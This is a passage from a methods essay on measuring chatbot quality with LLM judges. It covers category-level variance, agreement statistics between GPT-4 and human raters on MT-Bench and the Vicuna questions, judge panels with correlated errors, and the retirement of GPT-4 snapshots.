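A claim about "unseen tasks" is a claim about categories in general, and a test covers only a few of them. The formula for the variance of the mean therefore needs another term. Part of what repeated scoring treated as question variance is really variation between categories, because a model may be much better than its opponent at writing and worse at maths. If the n questions are divided equally among k categories, and the judge scores each pair R times,

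variance of the mean = σ_c²/k + (σ_w² + σₑ²/R)/n

Here σ_c is the standard deviation of the true lead across categories, σ_w is its standard deviation across questions within a category, and σₑ is the judge noise. The first term shrinks only with more categories, not with more questions or repeats.

In the scores for LLaMA and Alpaca, the standard deviation within categories is roughly 2.1 points, including judge noise. Between categories, it is roughly 1.0 with maths and 0.5 without it. The second estimate is not very reliable because it depends so heavily on three questions, so the table below shows the standard error for both values.

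| Test | Standard error if σ_c is 0.5 | Standard error if σ_c is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions from 4 categories | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 80 questions from 4 categories | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 400 questions from 4 categories | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 20 questions from 20 categories | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 80 questions from 20 categories | 0.26 | 0.32 |

With four categories, the standard error cannot fall below 0.25 or 0.50, however many questions are asked. Eighty questions from 20 categories are at least as informative about new categories as 400 questions from four. This helps evaluators with small budgets, because writing four questions on each of 20 topics costs less than writing 100 on each of four.

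Four is a realistic number of categories for the Shepherd-7B test. Fermi, counterfactual, coding and maths are the Vicuna categories least like Dolly's, and they contain only 30 questions in total. If Zhang and colleagues drew their 20 questions from these, they couldn't have made the test much larger without writing their own. They name three of the four and add "and others", so they may have used more categories.

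The choice of categories makes a large difference. Alpaca's mean lead over LLaMA is 1.0 over the whole Vicuna set, 0.6 over the 30 questions in those four categories and 0.26 over the 23 in the three that Zhang and colleagues name. Leaving out the three maths questions brings it back up to 0.8. GPT-4 is also a poor judge of maths, so a few doubtful scores could greatly affect a test like this.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. This method increases the standard error when questions in the same group tend to give similar results. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

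Treating the nine Vicuna labels as groups raises the standard error of Alpaca's lead over LLaMA from 0.26 to 0.32. Even 0.32 is probably too low, because Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from clustered standard errors are also too narrow in small tests, and nine groups are very few. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) covers how to plan the precision of evaluations from earlier results.

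An evaluator who claims only that a model did better on Fermi and counterfactual questions can leave out σ_c, because those categories were tested. σ_c is needed only for claims about untested categories. The formula also assumes that the tested categories were picked at random from all the things people ask chatbots, but the Vicuna group didn't pick them that way.

### Broader tests

The 953 Open Assistant messages in QLoRA are a better sample of what people ask, because volunteers wrote them during conversations. They come in several languages, which may be one reason Vicuna-13B, tuned only on English, did worse on them. Dettmers and colleagues note that the Vicuna questions favour open models and the Open Assistant messages favour ChatGPT. An 80-question test in English couldn't have revealed this, even with thousands more questions of the same kind.

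Research on federated tuning has also moved to broader tests. OpenFedLLM, a framework released in 2024, covers seven federated training methods, eight training datasets and more than 30 evaluation measures. FedLLM-Bench, from the same year, has four datasets, each split among 38 to 747 clients according to who wrote or supplied the data. This is more realistic than splitting a single collection such as Dolly. Using several datasets also shows whether one training method still outperforms another when the data change, which a single run of Shepherd-7B could not show.

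## Checking GPT-4's verdicts against people and other judges

Order swaps, repeats and length checks can expose faults in GPT-4's scores, but they can't show how often people would agree with its verdicts. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched the majority of three human labellers on 53% to 63% of the Vicuna questions, while Zheng and colleagues found over 80% agreement with people on MT-Bench. Most of this gap disappears when both figures include ties.

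### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts that match. Suppose that a judge and a group of people both compare chatbots A and B on 80 questions, with these results:

| | People prefer A | People prefer B | People declare a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge prefers A** | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| **Judge prefers B** | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| **Judge declares a tie** | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The verdicts match on 28 + 20 + 6 = 54 questions, or 67.5%. Excluding every question on which either side declared a tie raises agreement to 80%, or 48 of the remaining 60 questions.

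Some matches happen by chance. A judge that guessed at random would match people a third of the time with three possible verdicts and half the time with two. A more exact figure takes into account how often each side gives each verdict. The judge prefers A on 50% of the questions and people do on 45%, so by chance both would prefer A on 22.5%. The same sum gives 13.1% for B and 2.5% for ties, and the total is 38.1%. *Kappa* measures how far the agreement exceeds this level:

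kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa is a version for larger groups. With observed agreement of 0.675 and chance agreement of 0.381, kappa is (0.675 − 0.381)/(1 − 0.381) = 0.47. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one chatbot nearly always wins. If the judge and people each prefer A 95% of the time and B the rest, chance agreement is 90.5%, and matching on 92% of questions gives a kappa of only 0.16.

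*Rank correlation* compares the order in which the judge and people rank several chatbots. Kendall's tau is the share of chatbot pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine chatbots make 36 pairs, so if the rankings disagree on six of them, tau is (30 − 6)/36 = 0.67. Spearman's correlation also runs from −1 to 1, but gives more weight to large differences in a chatbot's rank. Rankings can agree well even when individual verdicts don't, because mistakes that don't consistently favour one chatbot tend to cancel out over many questions.

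### Graduate students on MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues collected MT-Bench answers from six chatbots: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. Each rater saw a question with answers from two unnamed chatbots, voted on the first turn, and then did the same for the second. The instructions resembled GPT-4's prompt, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly. For some questions, such as those on maths, raters could also see a reference solution.

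Raters earned $20 for 20 questions, or about $35 an hour according to the study. At that rate, they spent less than two minutes on each question, reading four answers and voting twice.

GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a conflict between its two verdicts counted as a tie. These are the results for the first turn:

| Comparison | All votes | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
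| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and the majority of people | 67% | 85% |
| One person and the majority of people | 81% | 90% |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

On the second turn, GPT-4 agreed with a person in 66% of cases, and two people agreed with each other in 67%. Excluding ties, the figures were 85% and 82%.

The "over 80%" claim therefore depends on leaving out ties, which removes 484 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. The published percentages imply that both declared a tie in only about a third of those 484, while in the rest one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. The 85% figure measures how often GPT-4 picks the same winner as a person when both have a preference, but it is a poor estimate of how often their verdicts match once ties are counted.

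Leaving out ties also makes inconsistent judges look more reliable than they are. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 3,000 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time and GPT-3.5 83%. Including ties lowered these figures to 64% and 54%, which widened the gap from 4 to 10 percentage points. GPT-3.5 often changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Those cases were counted as ties, so excluding ties removed many of its hardest cases.

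GPT-4 agreed with a person more often than two people agreed with each other, but this doesn't make it a better judge than a person. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, while a judge that votes A matches two of the three people. If 90% of people prefer the more popular answer on every question, two people will agree 82% of the time, and a judge that always picks the popular answer will match a person 90% of the time. GPT-4's 85% lies between these figures. The majority row is a stricter test, and GPT-4 does worse on it than the average rater, though each rater's score is raised because their own vote counts towards the majority.

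The figures also depend on which chatbots the study included. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose with the gap between two chatbots' win rates, from about 70% for close pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Many comparisons were easy to judge because they included LLaMA-13B, which won 15% or fewer of its comparisons in every category. If agreement were 95% on eight of the 15 pairs and 75% on the other seven, the average would be about 86%, but an evaluator comparing two similar chatbots should expect 75%.

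When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the study's software showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the disagreements probably came from careless human votes. But GPT-4 also writes persuasive explanations for wrong verdicts, so a changed vote is weaker evidence than one cast before seeing the explanation.

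### Crowdworkers on the Vicuna questions

Dettmers and colleagues ran a human study because they considered GPT-4's reliability unproven. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to compare chatbots' answers to the 80 Vicuna questions. Three workers judged each pair of answers, and GPT-4 judged the same chatbots with a prompt that allowed ties. The researchers then calculated one set of Elo ratings from the workers' verdicts and another from GPT-4's.

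| Chatbot | Elo from people | Rank | Elo from GPT-4 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1 | 1348 | 1 |
| Guanaco 65B | 1023 | 2 | 1022 | 2 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1010 | 3 | 879 | 8 |
| Guanaco 33B | 1009 | 4 | 992 | 3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 984 | 5 | 974 | 4 |
| Guanaco 13B | 975 | 6 | 913 | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 7 | 966 | 5 |
| Bard | 909 | 8 | 902 | 7 |

The paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.55 and a Kendall's tau of 0.43 between the two rankings. The eight ranks in the table give slightly higher values, 0.62 and 0.57, so the published figures may cover a different set of chatbots. Guanaco 7B causes most of the disagreement. Without it, the two rankings differ only in the order of Guanaco 13B and ChatGPT, and tau rises to 0.90.

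People may have overrated Guanaco 7B. GPT-4 ranked the four Guanaco models by size, as one would expect from models tuned on the same data, while people put the smallest second among the four. People's ratings imply that Guanaco 65B would beat Guanaco 7B only 52% of the time, compared with about 70% under GPT-4's ratings. The workers may have missed factual errors in fluent answers, as crowdworkers did with the models imitating ChatGPT, or they may have valued something that didn't affect GPT-4's ratings. With 80 questions, chance could also have moved Guanaco 7B up a few places, since only 35 points separate it from sixth place and one point from Guanaco 33B.

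On single questions, GPT-4 agreed weakly with the workers' majority, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25. The workers agreed with one another more, with a kappa of 0.42, but less so when both chatbots were strong. When Dettmers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with Guanaco 65B's themselves, they disagreed with one another about many of them. For pairs this close, there may be no single human preference for a judge to match.

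### Why the two studies differ

The difference in raters may not explain much of the gap in GPT-4's agreement with people, because people agreed with one another about equally well in both studies. If chance agreement is one third, the 63% agreement between people on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, close to the 0.42 among the Mechanical Turk workers. GPT-4's 67% agreement with the MT-Bench majority corresponds to about 0.50, twice the 0.25 on the Vicuna questions.

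On MT-Bench, GPT-4 matched the researchers' votes in 92% of first-turn cases without ties and the recruited raters' votes in 85%. People who study chatbots may look for the same qualities that GPT-4 rewards, while Mechanical Turk workers may look for different ones.

The chatbots in the Vicuna study were also closer in quality. Seven of the eight have human ratings between 909 and 1023, so the best of the seven would beat the worst only about 66% of the time. The study didn't include LLaMA-13B, which other chatbots beat easily. Half of MT-Bench's categories are maths, coding, reasoning and extraction, where GPT-4's verdicts rarely depend on the order of the answers. Most Vicuna questions are open-ended, and position bias is stronger there. Zheng and colleagues also counted conflicting verdicts as ties, which keeps some of that bias out of the comparison.

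These differences also account for the low figures from Wang and colleagues, who compared only ChatGPT and Vicuna, a fairly close pair, on the Vicuna questions and counted ties. Their best automatic result, 62.5%, is not far below the 66% on MT-Bench.

### Running a check

Agreement depends so much on the chatbots and questions that an evaluator can't safely use the figure from either study. A small check on the evaluator's own data is more informative.

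The evaluator should pick pairs of answers at random from the evaluation. People are most useful on pairs where GPT-4 changed its verdict after an order swap, but these pairs are harder than average, so the evaluator should report agreement on them separately. The evaluator should also remove the chatbots' names and any phrases that identify them, such as "As a model trained by Google", and shuffle the order of the answers for each rater. Raters should get the same criteria as GPT-4 and a rule for when to declare a tie, and they should vote before they see GPT-4's verdict.

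At least three people should rate each pair, because with only one rating the evaluator can't tell whether a disagreement comes from GPT-4's mistake or from an unusual rater. At the MT-Bench rate of $1 per question, three ratings of 80 pairs cost $240.

The evaluator can then make two comparisons:

- **With an individual:** how often GPT-4 matches a randomly chosen rater, next to how often two raters match each other.
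- **With the majority:** how often GPT-4 matches the majority, next to how often a single rater does.

To make the majority comparison fair, the evaluator leaves out one rater at a time and scores both GPT-4 and that rater against the majority of the others, so neither gets credit for its own vote. If the others split evenly, a match with either side can count as half, which is how Zheng and colleagues handle split votes. Five raters work better than three, because leaving out one of three leaves only two, who will often split.

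A check on 80 pairs gives only a rough estimate of a judge's agreement rate. For 54 matches out of 80, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 57% to 77%. That is precise enough to identify a judge that is close to guessing, but not to choose between two decent judges.

The direction of the mismatches matters as much as their number. In the example with chatbots A and B, the judge and people picked opposite winners on 12 of the 60 decisive questions, six in each direction, so A won 34 questions by either count. If the judge had preferred A on all 12, the agreement would still be 80%, but A would win 40 questions according to the judge and only 28 according to people. The judge would then rate A the better chatbot even though people preferred B on 32 of the 60 questions.

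### Changing the judge

When human labels are unavailable, evaluators often repeat a comparison with another company's model, and the results can change a lot. Zhu and colleagues had five models grade their own and one another's MT-Bench answers, one answer at a time. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave itself 8.02 points, tying for first, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 5.99 and ranked it last.

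Part of this is due to strictness, which matters less in pairwise comparison. But the models' ranking also changed, which strictness alone can't explain.

Han and Kim also used their five judges' verdicts on Arena conversations to see how changing the judge affects the ranking of the nine models. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, prompt and analysis before collecting the main verdicts. They predicted that the judges would often disagree with single votes but would still rank the models much as people did, with a median tau above 0.8.

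| Judge | Kappa with voters | Tau with voters' ranking | Clear results that matched the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 20 of 21 |

The last column covers the 23 pairs of models where voters had a statistically significant preference, and counts only the judge's results that were also significant.

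The median tau was 0.67, so the prediction failed. Of the 36 possible pairs of models, Flash-Lite and Haiku each ordered two differently from the voters, Opus and Sonnet each ordered six differently, and Luna 15. Some of these differences may be noise in the votes, because voters had no clear favourite in 10 of the 33 pairs the study compared directly.

The low kappas understate how well the judges agreed with voters. Han and Kim left out conversations that the voter had called a tie, but the judges could still declare ties. They did so 12% to 22% of the time, and all those verdicts counted as mismatches. Each conversation also had only one voter. The two larger Claude models matched voters less often than the small, cheap Haiku, which could mean that they give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, but the study can't test this.

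The researchers planned to use six judges but dropped one after seeing the results of the three Claude judges, because they didn't open the account they needed to run it. They disclose this change, which is the kind that preregistration is meant to prevent. The main prediction would still have failed with the sixth judge included. Even if that judge had ranked the models exactly as the voters did, the median would have been only 0.78.

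Adding a second judge had limited benefit. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were right on 22, so combining them did no better than using either alone. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's errors, and seven of the eight remaining results were correct, but the other 15 pairs got no result. Without human votes, someone could not tell which of these situations applied to their judges.

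More verdicts didn't make up for a judge that matched voters poorly. In 23 pairs of models, voters preferred one model at least 60% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably identified the voters' favourite in 22 of these pairs with 25 verdicts. With up to 100 verdicts, Luna failed on 16 pairs, Opus on eight and Sonnet on six. A small set of human labels that shows which judge to use would help more than thousands of extra verdicts from a poorly matched judge.

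### Panels of judges

Another option is to have several judges vote. If nine judges were each right 68% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 88% of the time, but real judges tend to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors and converted the average into a number of independent votes:

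effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five judges give 1.96, and at the same correlation, adding more judges can't raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, while Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel. On two other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%.

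Kohli also found 2.0 effective votes on a pairwise preference test, which is closer to comparing chatbots' answers than classifying sentences is. Han and Kim saw a similar pattern. Three judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of conversations, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. This evidence is weaker, because good judges will all disagree with a voter who has unusual preferences.

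Panels are still useful, mainly because they protect against choosing a bad judge. An evaluator needs human labels to find out which judge is best, and someone who picks one without them should expect an average judge. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main task, 4.5 points below the panel. In the Arena study, the majority vote of the five judges ranked the models better than three of those judges did individually.

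This protection need not require more calls. Zhu and colleagues suggest rotating the judges, so that each of five judges handles a fifth of the calls. Every model then gets the same mixture of strict and lenient judges. With five calls per question on MT-Bench, a single randomly chosen judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of simulated evaluations, compared with 20% for rotation. The full panel was the standard here, so a bias that all five judges share would remain and wouldn't show up in these figures. In pairwise comparison, the same judge should see both orders of a pair, or the evaluator can't separate position bias from a difference between judges.

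### Which GPT-4 snapshots still work

Anyone who wants to repeat a 2023 evaluation now has to use a different judge. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 snapshot, on 26 March 2026. That snapshot produced the example judgments that Zheng and colleagues published, and it almost certainly scored the original Vicuna answers. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 Turbo and the June 2023 snapshot, gpt-4-0613, for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and by mid-November it no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns.

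The Vicuna script requests "gpt-4", a name that pointed to gpt-4-0613 and that OpenAI retired along with that model. A developer points out in *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the November 2023 preview, which Hu and colleagues used in their length experiments, had already been retired in March. OpenAI's standard service no longer accepts requests for any of these models, although the company may arrange dedicated access for some customers.

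Two snapshots of GPT-4o and one each of GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini still work, but OpenAI plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027. They are different models from GPT-4, so they can't reproduce its scores. OpenAI gave only three months' notice of the shutdown, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six. If a comparison needs one of these models as its judge throughout, it has to be finished before that date.

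Anyone can still use the saved data from 2023 to recalculate a win rate, apply a different rule for ties or add an interval. LMSYS published GPT-4's reviews of the Vicuna answers, Zheng and colleagues released their human votes, and Dettmers and colleagues released the chatbots' answers with both human and GPT-4 verdicts. But no one can get another score from GPT-4, for example to measure its noise on a pair that it judged only once.

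Scoring the old answers with a new judge produces a new evaluation. To add a 2026 chatbot to a 2023 table, the evaluator has to rejudge every pair with the new judge, or the table will mix verdicts from two judges. The evaluator can check the new judge by running it on the saved MT-Bench answers and comparing its agreement with the old human votes to GPT-4's 66% and 85%. High agreement calls for some caution, because the votes have been public since 2023 and a newer model may have seen them in training.

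Future evaluations can avoid part of this problem by using a judge whose weights the evaluator can download and keep. In an early attempt, Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B as a judge on 20,000 Arena votes. It matched voters 85.5% of the time when ties were excluded, close to GPT-4's 87%, but only 56.8% with ties included, compared with GPT-4's 64%. Open models have improved greatly since then. With a closed judge, the evaluator should record the exact snapshot and publish every prompt, answer and verdict. Han and Kim released all their verdicts because their five judges may disappear too.
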